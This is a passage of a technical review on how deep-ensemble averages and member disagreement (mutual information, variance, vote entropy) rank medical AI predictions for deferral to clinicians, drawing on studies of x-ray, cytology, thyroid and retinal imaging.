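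However, the average already reflects some of the disagreement. Four of the five members, used alone, would have diagnosed C with a confidence of 0.99, and averaging in the fifth lowers that to 0.80. The entropy of the average equals the members' average entropy plus the mutual information, so a hospital that defers based on the average uses both. If it used mutual information alone, it would ignore the uncertainty in each member's own prediction and let the AI diagnose patient A, for whom the ensemble is barely better than a coin toss.

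The measures of disagreement can also rank patients differently. Variance and vote entropy put B first, but mutual information puts C slightly ahead of B because it gives more weight to conflicts between members that are nearly certain, as C's are. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead add up each member's Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) from the ensemble average. This sum is exactly *M* times the mutual information, so it ranks patients in the same order as mutual information.

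Vote entropy is the crudest of these measures because it counts only the members' predicted classes and ignores their probabilities. Five members at 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45 have a vote entropy of 0.673, the same as patient B's, although their mutual information is only 0.005. Members ranging from 0.55 to 0.99 have a vote entropy of zero because they all predict disease. Vote entropy also produces many ties. It has only three possible values with five members, and 26 with the 50 that Liu and colleagues used, so a hospital may find no threshold that defers exactly 20% of its patients. In both of the chest x-ray tasks, the members voted unanimously for every patient.

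### Does disagreement isolate epistemic uncertainty?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement between ensemble members measures epistemic uncertainty, as is usually assumed, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher for images unlike the training data. If disagreement measures it separately from ambiguity, disagreement should be higher for those images than for images like the training data, even when the members' own uncertainty is the same for both.

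Abe and colleagues tested 13 ensembles of five networks each, with ten ensembles trained on small photographs and three on ImageNet. They compared familiar images with shifted ones, which others had collected differently or artificially corrupted. Variance among the members' predictions was generally higher on the shifted images. But among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, variance was nearly the same for both groups, and the remaining differences were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The higher variance on shifted images therefore accompanied higher uncertainty in the individual members and added little information beyond it. Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

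Mutual information correctly measures how far the ensemble members' predictions differ. But the members share a design, a dataset and its labels, so they are a narrow sample of the models that might be right. Calling their disagreement "epistemic uncertainty" therefore overstates what mutual information measures.

### Liu and colleagues' ensemble entropy

The second uncertainty score in Liu and colleagues' method is the ensemble entropy discussed earlier. In the notation used here, its published formula is

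$$u_e=-\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m\ln q_m,$$

where $q_m$ is again member *m*'s probability of disease. Entropy applies to probabilities that add up to 1, and these do not: for patient A they add up to 2.75. The formula also leaves out the matching terms for the probability of no disease, which is why a member at 0.1 scores higher than an equally sure member at 0.9. Each member's contribution rises from zero at a probability of 0 to a peak at about 0.37, then falls back to zero at a probability of 1.

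| Members' probabilities of disease | Ensemble entropy as published | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 five times | 1.15 | 0 |
| 0.90 five times | 0.47 | 0 |
| Patient A: 0.55 five times | 1.64 | 0 |
| Patient B: 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Patient C: 0.99 four times, 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

A patient to whom every member assigns a probability of 0.10 has nearly twice the ensemble entropy of patient B, on whom the members disagree. Patient C has the highest mutual information of the five but the lowest ensemble entropy. If a hospital deferred the patients with the highest ensemble entropy, it would tend to send clinicians patients whom every member considers probably healthy, and leave the AI to diagnose some of the patients on whom its members disagree most.

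Liu and colleagues describe both of their scores as measures of epistemic uncertainty. Vote entropy measures disagreement, but ensemble entropy, as published, mixes disagreement with ambiguity and with the predicted diagnosis. Adding the missing terms and dividing by *M* would turn it into the members' average entropy, which treats the diagnoses equally but does not measure disagreement. Triage by ensemble entropy failed in their experiments, but this is therefore weak evidence against mutual information, which they did not test. LDU is less vulnerable to the flaws in ensemble entropy because its second network also receives all 50 members' probabilities.

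### A better average

An ensemble can improve deferral in two ways. Its average prediction may estimate class probabilities better than a single network's, and disagreement among its members may add information that the average lacks. Researchers can easily confuse these two effects when they compare an ensemble with a single network.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the average to be better. Suppose patient B is sick, and score each probability of disease by its squared distance from 1. The five members' squared errors average 0.3745, and the squared error of their average, 0.55, is 0.2025. The difference is 0.172, exactly the variance in the table. If B is healthy instead, the errors are 0.4745 and 0.3025, and the difference is again 0.172. The general rule is

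$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q_m-y)^2-(\bar q-y)^2=V,$$

where *y* is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one.

So the ensemble's squared error is never higher than its members' average squared error, and the reduction is largest where the members disagree most. This reduction is the same whichever diagnosis is true, so variance measures how much averaging helps for a patient, not how likely the averaged diagnosis is to be wrong. The best single member can still have a lower squared error than the ensemble, and a lower squared error does not guarantee a better ranking of patients.

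In Albzour and Lam's Pap smear study, averaging two networks halved AURC. They ranked images by the maximum class probability of the average and did not measure disagreement, so the result is evidence only for the benefit of averaging. Their explanation is that averaging suppresses confident mistakes made by only one network. For example, if one network gives a normal cell a 97% chance of being abnormal and the other gives it 30%, the average is 63.5%. The diagnosis is still wrong, but the image moves from the top of the confidence ranking towards the bottom, where images are deferred.

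Averaging moves probabilities towards the middle, which can also explain why calibration got worse. Albzour and Lam corrected each network's probabilities with its own temperature and then averaged them, which lowered confidence again wherever the two networks differed. Fitting another temperature to the average might have corrected some of this loss of confidence without changing the ranking.

The average also missed more abnormal images than the better single network. It combined two different network designs, both pretrained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't test the standard method of training one design from several random starts. The AURC difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but Albzour and Lam urge caution because the test used five rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training data.

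Their other results are less clear. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained nine designs on a different, five-class set of cervical cell images. Their selection procedure chose the same two designs, and their average had a 43% lower AURC than the best single network. Over 15 evaluations, none of the improvements on individual measures was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also report that in an earlier study of liquid-based samples, ensembles did not consistently improve reliability once the single networks were well calibrated. Averaging plausibly helps in this field, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

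A hospital may not need an ensemble even if it clearly outperforms one of its members, because a larger single network may do as well. Abe and colleagues compared an average of four networks with one wider network. The two had nearly identical squared-error scores on familiar photographs (0.084) and on a newly collected test set (0.210). They also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on the familiar photographs and 0.76 on the new ones. In a broader comparison, ensembles did no better on shifted images than single networks that performed equally well on familiar ones.

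Abe and colleagues conclude that a suitable larger network can match an ensemble, though they acknowledge that training one is not always straightforward. They used everyday photographs and measured accuracy, probability scores and calibration, so it remains unclear whether the larger network would be as good at choosing patients to defer. Their result still suggests that Liu and colleagues' comparison needs a single larger network as a control. LDU uses 50 diagnostic networks and LD uses one, so part of LDU's advantage could come from its much greater total capacity.

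### Cost and shared pretrained weights

An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and to run as one member, and five times as much storage. Most of the benefit to the average comes from the first few members. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on ImageNet, the error rate fell as follows:

| Members | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 20.5% |
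| 3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 19.1% |
| 10 | 18.7% |

Five members achieved 88% of the improvement that ten did, so the 50 members in Liu and colleagues' study are probably more than a good average needs, although vote entropy benefits from the finer steps that more members provide. A developer can also train one network to imitate the ensemble average. This removes most of the computation needed to run the ensemble, but a single network has no members whose disagreement can be measured.

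Medical datasets are often small, so developers commonly take a network already trained on a larger collection and adjust it to the medical task, which is called fine-tuning. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights mostly lack the different random starting weights that make ensemble members differ, and they often stay in one basin, according to *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024). *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that ensembles of language models such as BERT tend to gain only marginally when built this way. New random weights in the last layer and a different order of examples are not enough to move the members far apart.

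Liu and colleagues' heart attack task is an extreme case because all 50 members used the same BERT model, pretrained on discharge summaries and with its weights fixed, and differed only in the layers on top. If BERT represents a phrase in a misleading way, every member receives the same misleading representation, and their predictions may not differ. Still, for 60% of patients, at least one member's vote differed from the rest.

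One remedy is to start the members from different pretrained networks. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that this produced better ensembles than varying only the fine-tuning when data were scarce. Training members to make different predictions is less promising. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined roughly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging diversity during training consistently made ensembles of large networks worse, because the loss in the members' individual accuracy outweighed the benefit of diversity. High disagreement alone is therefore not a sign of a good ensemble.

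### Cheaper substitutes

Jaeger and colleagues' dropout averages come from Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation than a deep ensemble because it reruns one trained network with random parts switched off. On images of handwritten digits and house numbers, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that deep ensembles gave better accuracy and probability scores than the same number of dropout passes. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that dropout variants stay close to the network they came from.

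Sharma used this method to choose which brain MRI images to defer. The dropout units were in the final layers, and each image went through 20 passes. Sharma averaged the 20 sets of probabilities and deferred the images whose average had the highest entropy. Deferring 5% of the 1,112 test images (about 56) removed roughly half of the 40 or so errors and raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98% for both network designs.

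Sharma describes the spread of the passes as the uncertainty signal, but the entropy of their average is also high when all the passes agree that an image is ambiguous. An image like patient A's would rank near the top. The result supports deferring patients based on an averaged probability, but it does not show that disagreement between passes was useful.

It may also be somewhat optimistic, because the data had no patient identifiers and different slices from one patient's scan could appear in both the training and test sets. Sharma did group near-identical images so that none appeared in both sets, after an earlier version without this step had reached a misleading accuracy of 98.9%.

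Random passes can also make the same trained network give the same patient a different result on a second run. Sharma found that about one diagnosis in 1,112 changed. For one of the two designs, AURC was 0.0105 in one evaluation and 0.0091 in another, and Sharma attributes the difference to the random passes. A hospital that needs to reproduce a deferral decision would have to reuse the same random choices. An ordinary deep ensemble avoids this problem because its members' weights do not change between runs.

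Another option that takes less computation than a deep ensemble is to combine copies of a network saved during one training run. Rabanser reports that this matched or exceeded the best existing methods for selective prediction. Fort and colleagues found such copies very similar, but the few cases on which they differ may be enough for deferral, which only requires ranking the likely errors first.

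Sharma's study does not compare dropout with a deep ensemble or with deferral on an ordinary single-pass probability, so it does not show how much deferral quality is lost by using dropout, which needs less computation than an ensemble. Sharma had already trained five networks of each design from different random seeds, so averaging the outputs of each group of five would have provided a small ensemble. One pass with dropout switched off would have provided the simpler baseline.

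## Whether disagreement adds anything to the average

A hospital that ranks patients by the ensemble average already uses some of the members' disagreement, because conflicting predictions pull the average towards the middle. It could also give the disagreement extra weight of its own. There is a short argument against doing so:

1. The aim is to leave as few errors as possible among the retained patients at a given deferral rate.
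2. Every deferral costs the same, and every model error that reaches a clinician brings the same gain.
3. Among patients with the same ensemble average, the error rate does not depend on how much the members disagree.

The hospital should therefore rank patients by the average alone. Patients A and B above both have an average of 0.55, so it would not matter which of them went to the clinician.

The argument also needs to assume that the chance of an error falls steadily as the maximum class probability rises. The premises don't imply this, only that the chance of an error depends on the average alone. The assumption may not hold if a disease is rarer in use than in training, as it would be with Liu and colleagues' trimmed heart attack data. The hospital would then have to correct the average before using it to rank patients, but it would still have no use for the disagreement.

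### Unfamiliar patients and unequal gains

A test set may contain few unusual patients, which is one reason to reject the stated aim. A hospital also wants a warning when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, even if such patients are too rare to affect the measured error rate.

Disagreement may not be the best way to detect unfamiliar images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, including deep ensembles. In one test, the methods had to distinguish ordinary ImageNet photographs from artificially corrupted ones. For methods that produce several predictions per image, the best score was often not a measure of disagreement. The best method overall measured how far an image lay from the training data in the network's internal features, but it had been tuned on the same kind of corruption and lost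 its lead when the corruption was stronger. A hospital could therefore rank patients by the average and run a separate check for unfamiliar images.

A missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, so the assumption of equal harms and benefits is easier to challenge. But unequal harm alone is no reason to use the models' disagreement, because the hospital can rank patients by expected harm calculated from the ensemble's average prediction.

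A better objection is that a clinician may be able to help one patient more than the other. Patient A's film may be so ambiguous that a clinician would also be guessing. The ensemble members may disagree about patient B because the training data contained few similar cases, and an experienced clinician might recognise the condition at once. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right about either patient, and the clinician has a 60% chance with A and a 95% chance with B. Deferring A then raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 5 percentage points, and deferring B by 40.

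If the numbers really looked like this, the hospital should defer B first, but it could not learn this from the average. The objection holds only if disagreement picks out gaps in the model's knowledge rather than ambiguity in the film, and if clinicians do better on the patients it picks out. The evidence on the first condition, discussed below, is discouraging, and the second can only be settled with data on clinicians' diagnoses.

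### Equal averages and error rates

In an ideal ensemble, patients with equal averages would have equal error rates. The members of such an ensemble are a large sample of all possible models, drawn in proportion to how plausible each one is given the training data. The probability that a patient is sick is then the average of the members' probabilities. Two patients with an average of 0.55 both have a 55% chance of disease, even if the members agree closely about one and differ widely about the other.

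Real ensembles are small and their members are alike in many ways, so their averages are only estimates. The strongest objection to the third premise is that these estimates are less reliable where the members disagree. Patient C's average of 0.80 comes from four members at 0.99 and one at 0.04. If training had happened to produce two members at 0.04, the average would have been 0.61, and with none it would have been 0.99. If all five members had given 0.80, the average would look much more stable.

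However, an unstable average is not necessarily too high. The four confident members may usually be right and the fifth usually wrong, in which case patients like C would have a lower error rate than their average implies. Averaging may have made Albzour and Lam's Pap smear ensemble too cautious in this way. In such an ensemble, deferring extra patients because the members disagree would send clinicians the wrong patients.

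Any calibration that uses only the average gives A and B the same new value, which illustrates Rabanser's point that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. *JUCAL* (2026) instead calibrates an ensemble with two parameters, one mainly for aleatoric uncertainty and one mainly for epistemic uncertainty, though it acknowledges that no method can adjust either in complete isolation. A correction with a separate parameter for disagreement can give A and B different values, but whether it should depends on how often the ensemble is wrong about such patients.

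To test whether disagreement adds anything to the average, a researcher would sort patients into narrow bands by their ensemble average, split each band in half by disagreement, and compare the error rates of the halves. If the half with higher disagreement has more errors, the hospital should defer those patients first, but if the rates match, it can ignore disagreement. The researcher could also fit a statistical model that predicts errors from the average, add disagreement as an input, and see whether the predictions improve on new patients.

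The bands have to be narrow because the average limits how much the members can disagree. With two diagnoses, the variance cannot exceed $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, which is 0.25 at an average of 0.50 and 0.0099 at 0.99. In a wide band, the half with high disagreement would mostly contain patients with less certain averages, so its error rate could be higher even if disagreement added nothing to the average. The test also needs a fair number of patients. With 5,000 patients and an overall error rate of 11%, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points between the halves.

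Most published comparisons rank patients once by the average and once by disagreement, then report which ranking gives the lower AURC. This helps a hospital choose if it can use only one signal, but it doesn't test whether disagreement adds anything to the average. Disagreement could have a much higher AURC and still separate right from wrong diagnoses among patients with the same average.

### A theorem in favour of the average

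Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, prove a theorem that favours the average over the variance. They treat each member's probability of disease for patient *i* as a random draw from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. They assume that $\alpha_i$ is larger when the disease is more severe and that $\alpha_i + \beta_i$ equals the same constant, *c*, for every patient.

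The theorem concerns two patients whom the ensemble would call healthy, one closer to the dividing line than the other. A good uncertainty score should rank the more ambiguous patient first. Tan and colleagues show that the expected difference between the two patients' scores is larger for the average than for the variance. From this they derive an upper limit on how often each score could misorder the patients, and conclude that the limit is lower for the average. The risk of misordering shrinks for both scores as the ensemble grows, and with infinitely many members the two scores rank patients identically.

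The assumption about *c* does most of the work here. The mean and variance of patient *i*'s beta distribution are

$$\mu_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{c},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac{\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}{1+c}.$$

Since *c* is the same for everyone, the mean determines the variance. Two patients with a mean of 0.55 must have the same variance, so patients A and B cannot both exist. Fitting each patient's actual mean and variance would require an infinite *c* for A, about 0.44 for B, and about 0.11 for C.

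The theorem therefore excludes the disputed case by assuming that the second score contains no information beyond the average. Under that assumption, it shows that the second score is a noisier version of the average.

Even this narrower result is incomplete, because the theorem compares only the expected differences between patients' scores. The risk of ranking two patients in the wrong order also depends on how much the score varies from one ensemble to another, which the theorem leaves in an unspecified constant. Multiplying every patient's variance by 100 would make the differences in variance larger than the differences in the average without changing the order of the patients.

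When Tan and colleagues' assumption holds, the variance should still be a noisier signal than the average. As the mean rises from 0.40 to 0.50, $\mu(1-\mu)$ rises only from 0.24 to 0.25. With a small ensemble, such a slight change in variance could easily go undetected, while the 0.10 shift in the average is much easier to detect.

### The diabetic retinopathy experiment

Tan and colleagues tested the two scores on retinal photographs, using networks that separate diabetic retinopathy needing referral (moderate or worse) from milder disease and healthy eyes. They used 58,125 photographs for development and 30,577 for testing. In their scheme, clinicians already review every photograph the ensemble classifies as positive, so the uncertainty score is used only to select negative results for a second look.

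At a nominal rate of 5% uncertain negatives, reviewing the photographs selected using the average reduced missed cases by 29.08%, from about 2,705 to 1,918. Selecting them using the variance reduced missed cases by 26.14%, to 1,998. These networks had trained on a fifth of the available photographs of mild and moderate disease. When the training set included all of them, the reductions were 25.93% with the average and 14.74% with the variance.

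The comparison is not quite fair, because at the same nominal rate the average flagged more photographs than the variance did (1,572 versus 1,159 with the full training set). The share of flagged photographs that turned out to be missed disease is a safer measure. Tan and colleagues report it for ensembles of ten networks, for Monte Carlo dropout, and for test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered versions of the same image.

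| Type of ensemble | Mild and moderate photographs used in training | Missed disease among those flagged by the average | Missed disease among those flagged by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks | 20% | 35.9% | 31.0% |
| Ten networks | 100% | 37.8% | 26.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20% | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| Test-time augmentation | 20% | 30.7% | 18.7% |
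| Test-time augmentation | 100% | 29.6% | 19.1% |

The average did better than the variance in every row. On Messidor-2, a second collection of 1,748 photographs, the two were closer for the ten-network ensembles, and variance was sometimes slightly ahead.

Tan and colleagues also combined the photographs flagged by either score, which comes closer to testing whether disagreement adds anything. With the smaller training set, at the 5% rate, the variance flagged 284 photographs that the average had not, and about 20% of them were missed disease. If clinicians had instead continued down the average's list to the 10% rate, they would have reviewed another 1,558 photographs, about 22% of them missed disease. The first 284 of those would probably have contained a higher share of missed disease. The same calculation favours the average at the 1%, 2% and 10% rates, and at all four rates with the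 full training set.

So clinicians with time for more reviews would have found more missed disease by continuing to select photographs by the average than by switching to the variance. This still doesn't directly test whether the variance adds anything to the average, because the photographs that only the variance flagged had lower average probabilities of disease than the ones they were compared with. They might have contained less disease than those photographs but more than others with the same average.

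Tan and colleagues also departed from the standard deep ensemble. They could not get their networks to train well from random weights, so they built a "stacking ensemble" from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Its members had two designs and differed in their training samples, image resolution, data augmentation and length of training. Some of their disagreement may therefore reflect differences in quality, which would make it a worse guide to errors than disagreement among equally good members.

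### Thyroid ultrasound

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) is a newer medical study with an ensemble closer to the standard method. Sadib and colleagues trained networks to tell benign from malignant thyroid nodules on 5,000 ultrasound images, 3,574 of them malignant. They divided the images into five groups of 1,000 and tested on each group in turn, with five networks trained on the other images. The five networks had the same design and training set but different random seeds. They calibrated each network separately before averaging.

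They then used the ensemble in a two-step triage policy. Images with high uncertainty went to a radiologist, with the threshold set so that about 80% of images would pass. For those that passed, the policy was to suggest no biopsy if the average probability of cancer was low, recommend one if it was high, and send the image to a radiologist if it was in between. The table compares three uncertainty scores for the first step, with 95% confidence intervals for the triage results.

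| | Mutual information | Variance | Maximum average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.0450 | 0.0362 | 0.0310 |
| AUGRC | 0.0304 | 0.0262 | 0.0230 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% (26.6–35.8) | 30.0% (26.1–34.2) | 32.3% (25.5–38.5) |
| Malignant images with a "no biopsy" suggestion | 0.39% (0.08–0.70) | 0.22% (0.03–0.42) | 0.14% (0.03–0.28) |

The average ranked errors best and mutual information worst in all five test groups, on both AURC and AUGRC. The triage results are less certain because the missed-cancer rates correspond to about 14, 8 and 5 images out of 3,574, and their confidence intervals overlap. The policy based on the average also sent slightly more images to radiologists, which could explain part of its lower rate.

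The policy based on mutual information deferred some images for disagreement and then, in its second step, others for an intermediate average. If disagreement had added much to the average, this policy should have beaten the one that used the average in both steps. There is no sign that it did, although the numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The order of the three scores makes sense given how they relate to each other. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation for mutual information that, with two diagnoses, becomes

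$$I\approx\frac{V}{2\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}.$$

If the ensemble members' predictions typically differ from their average by 0.05 on two images, one with an average of 0.55 and the other with an average of 0.90, the two images have the same variance. But the mutual information is about 0.005 for the first image and 0.014 for the second, so a hospital using mutual information would defer the 0.90 image before the 0.55 image, even though its average prediction is much more confident. Mutual information divides out the part of the variance that follows the average, and what remains is a worse guide to errors. This fits the view that variance ranks errors well largely because it partly tracks the average.

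The members also disagreed very little. About four out of five images had mutual information below the threshold, which was between 0.007 and 0.011 in the five rounds, compared with 0.417 for Patient B. All five networks started from the same ImageNet weights, which tends to keep members similar. A more varied ensemble might have produced more useful disagreement.

Sadib and colleagues also compared the ensemble with its individual members. With cases ranked by maximum class probability, the single networks had a mean AURC of 0.0324, compared with 0.0310 for the average of all five. The improvement was consistent (the confidence interval for the difference was 0.0012 to 0.0017) but only about 4%. Ranking by the averaged probability instead of mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, reduced AURC by 31%. A hospital using one network's maximum class probability would therefore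 have ranked errors better than a hospital that trained five networks and deferred on their disagreement.

Despite these results, Sadib and colleagues kept mutual information as their primary score. They wanted to learn whether disagreement between independently trained networks could identify images that the system should not judge alone, and they did not want to choose a score by its performance on the test images. They acknowledge that mutual information was not the best score for ranking errors. Keeping to the original plan prevents a study from choosing its primary score after seeing the results, but it gives a hospital no reason to use a score that ranked errors less well.

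Sadib and colleagues' data had no patient identifiers, so images from one patient may have appeared in both the training and test sets. That could inflate all the results, but it is unlikely to explain such a consistent order. The 5,000 images, with an error rate of 11%, would also be enough for a useful version of the direct test, and the team has already calculated every member's probability for each image.

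### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The argument for sending patient B to a clinician before patient A assumes that mutual information measures gaps in what the model has learned and that the members' average entropy measures ambiguity. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in selective prediction.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well the split works in practice. They calculated both quantities for 12 methods that produce several predictions per image, then measured how similarly the two ranked the images. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. On ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, 11 of the 12 methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

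Some correlation between ambiguity and unfamiliarity is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also less common in the ImageNet training data, so a model has less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and attribute the rest to the formulas. When they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the measure of distance from the training data, the correlation was only 0.15. Two separate tools may therefore distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity better than one ensemble's uncertainty split into two parts.

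Mutual information and the members' average entropy add up to the entropy of the average prediction. Among patients with the same average prediction, such as A and B, one quantity must therefore fall as the other rises. If the two are highly correlated across a dataset, most of the differences between its images are differences in total uncertainty, which the average prediction already captures.

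However, correlation alone does not prove that the split has failed. Toure and Stephens cite a proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty must be correlated. On this view, each estimate should respond only to its own kind of uncertainty, even if both are high for the same patients. Toure and Stephens add that no current method fully achieves this. They also report, as de Jong and colleagues do, that the two kinds are harder to separate in pretrained models than in models trained from scratch. This is a problem for medical ensembles, which often start from pretrained weights.

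Small ensembles are also limited because, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, many combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are mathematically impossible with a finite number of members. When the ensemble is confident enough, its aleatoric uncertainty must be larger than its epistemic uncertainty.

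For example, if five members give a diagnosis an average probability of 0.99, they disagree most when four give it 1 and the fifth gives it 0.95. Even then, the mutual information is only 0.016, and the members' average entropy is 0.040. With 50 members and the same average, one could give the diagnosis 0.50 and the other 49 give it 1, which would make the mutual information 0.042 and the average entropy 0.014. The uncertainty can therefore seem to come mostly from ambiguity or mostly from unfamiliarity depending on the size of the ensemble, so a hospital with five networks can conclude little from which part is larger. Christensen and colleagues find that larger ensembles reduce this problem.

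Mucsányi and colleagues also tested deferral by measuring accuracy on the retained images across all deferral rates. Almost every method did well, but only a few beat a single ordinary network. In a related test of how well each method separated right from wrong predictions, most scored within 0.014 of that network on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results come from everyday photographs and, on ImageNet, from networks trained on more than a million images. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that models trained on little data may behave differently because they have more left to learn. Many medical models are trained on little data, so disagreement may be more useful in medicine than in these tests. However, disagreement also did poorly with the thyroid networks, which were each trained on only 3,000 images.

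### The best medical evidence for disagreement

Toure and Stephens provide the most promising medical result. They argue that mutual information is too blunt for medicine because it does not show which diagnoses the predictions conflict about. A conflict between healthy and mildly diseased matters less than one between healthy and severely diseased. They therefore calculate a separate score for each diagnosis *k*, half the variance of its predicted probability divided by the average probability:

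$$C_k=\frac{V_k}{2\,\bar p_k}.$$

Dividing by the average probability allows $C_k$ to be large even for rare diagnoses. If the average probability of severe disease is 0.01, the variance of the predictions cannot exceed about 0.01 however much they conflict, but $C_k$ can still approach 0.5.

Two patients can have the same average probability of severe disease, 0.10, but different values of $C_k$. If every prediction is 0.10, $C_k$ is zero. If one prediction in ten is 1 and the rest are 0, $C_k$ is 0.45. The score could therefore help if patients of the second kind have severe disease more often than those of the first.

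Toure and Stephens tested this on 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections, with no patient's images in both the training and test sets. They grouped diabetic retinopathy into four grades and counted the two worst as critical. They measured risk as the share of critical cases not deferred that the model called safe, summarised over all deferral rates. Deferring by the score for the critical grades reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information, and by 56.2% compared with variance.

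This is good evidence that how disagreement is measured matters when some errors are worse than others. But both figures come from comparing one measure of disagreement with another, so they do not show that disagreement improves on the average. Some of the improvement may come from concentrating on the critical grades, which an average-based score can also do. A fair comparison would use the average probability of a critical grade to find patients whom the model classifies as safe but who have an appreciable chance of severe disease.

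Toure and Stephens also trained a single Bayesian network rather than a deep ensemble. The network learns a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and they drew 30 sets of predictions from it. Across their experiments, the quality of this distribution affected the uncertainty estimates at least as much as the choice of score did, so a deep ensemble, especially one fine-tuned from shared weights, might not give the same result.

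## How a deferral rule learns from ensemble outputs

A hospital that defers based on the ensemble's average output, or on how much its members disagree, has to choose the formula itself. It could instead give every member's output to another network, which learns from past patients when to diagnose and when to defer. Liu and colleagues' method, learning to defer with uncertainty (LDU), does this in two stages.

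In stage one, the developer trains 50 networks for the same diagnostic task, each from different random starting weights, and runs all of them on each patient. This gives 50 probabilities of disease per patient, from which the developer calculates the ensemble entropy and the vote entropy. Stage two receives only these 52 numbers for each patient.

Stage two is a network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each and three outputs: disease, no disease and defer. The largest output is the system's answer. If each node has the usual bias term, the network has about 15,700 adjustable weights. That is far fewer than a diagnostic network for x-rays has, but more than the number of training cases, which ranged from about 9,700 to 12,000 across Liu and colleagues' four tasks.

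Stage two also makes the diagnosis, and its diagnosis can differ from the ensemble's. If the ensemble average is 0.55 but most past patients with similar outputs were healthy, stage two can output "no disease". Training one model on the outputs of others is called stacking, and it can improve diagnoses even when the system defers no patients. A better score for LDU may therefore come partly from better diagnoses and partly from a better choice of patients to defer.

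Liu and colleagues compare LDU with two simpler methods. Learning to defer without uncertainty (LD) uses one diagnostic network with an added defer output. Direct triage (DT) uses the 50 networks from stage one but does not train another model on their outputs. It defers every patient whose vote entropy is above a threshold.

| | LDU | LD | DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 50 diagnostic, 1 small | 1 diagnostic | 50 diagnostic |
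| Basis for deferral | 50 probabilities and two entropies | The patient's own data | Vote entropy |
| Decision | Largest of three outputs | Largest of three outputs | Threshold |
| To change the deferral rate | Change a weight in the loss and retrain | Change a weight in the loss and retrain | Move the threshold |

### What "using uncertainty" means

LDU has no built-in rule to defer when ensemble members disagree. Its training loss has no term for uncertainty, and the ensemble's outputs serve only as inputs to stage two. The network may learn to defer when members disagree, but it may also learn that some kinds of disagreement are harmless. Because the 50 probabilities are always in the same order, it could also learn to give one member more weight than another.

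Liu and colleagues say they took LDU's loss function from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). Their own contribution is to change the inputs. Mao (2024), however, lists LDU among the studies that improved on that loss function.

Two other papers use uncertainty in ways that LDU does not. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* addresses uncertainty about the deferral decision itself and lets the rule return a set of possible answers instead of a plain "defer" or "don't defer". *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* uses estimates of epistemic uncertainty to switch between whole deferral policies when the data change.

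### How much information each rule has

A deferral rule that uses only the predicted class has the least information. One network's probability provides more, because it determines the predicted class and also gives the network's confidence. The ensemble average combines the outputs of every member but does not show what any one of them predicted. A rule that uses all the members' outputs has the most information of the four, because it can calculate the average, the votes and any measure of disagreement.

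DT's vote entropy also comes from the members' outputs, but it discards most of the information in them, including which diagnosis has the majority. Four votes out of five for disease give the same entropy as four out of five for no disease.

Adding inputs cannot make the best possible rule worse, because the rule can always leave the new ones unused. Whether they improve it depends on the patients. Patients A and B above both have an ensemble average of 0.55, but the ensemble members agree on A and disagree on B. Suppose 55% of patients with outputs like A's are sick, 90% of those with outputs like B's are sick, and the two groups are equally common. Deferral has a loss of 0.2 and a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1.

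A rule based on the average must treat the two groups alike. Together, 72.5% of them are sick, so diagnosing disease has an expected loss of 0.275, and the rule defers everyone at a loss of 0.2 each. A rule that uses all the outputs defers patients like A and diagnoses those like B, for whom the expected loss is only 0.10, which brings the average loss to 0.15. In this example, the rule gains by retaining the patients about whom the members disagree. A threshold on disagreement would defer patients like B and diagnose those like A, at an average loss of 0.325.

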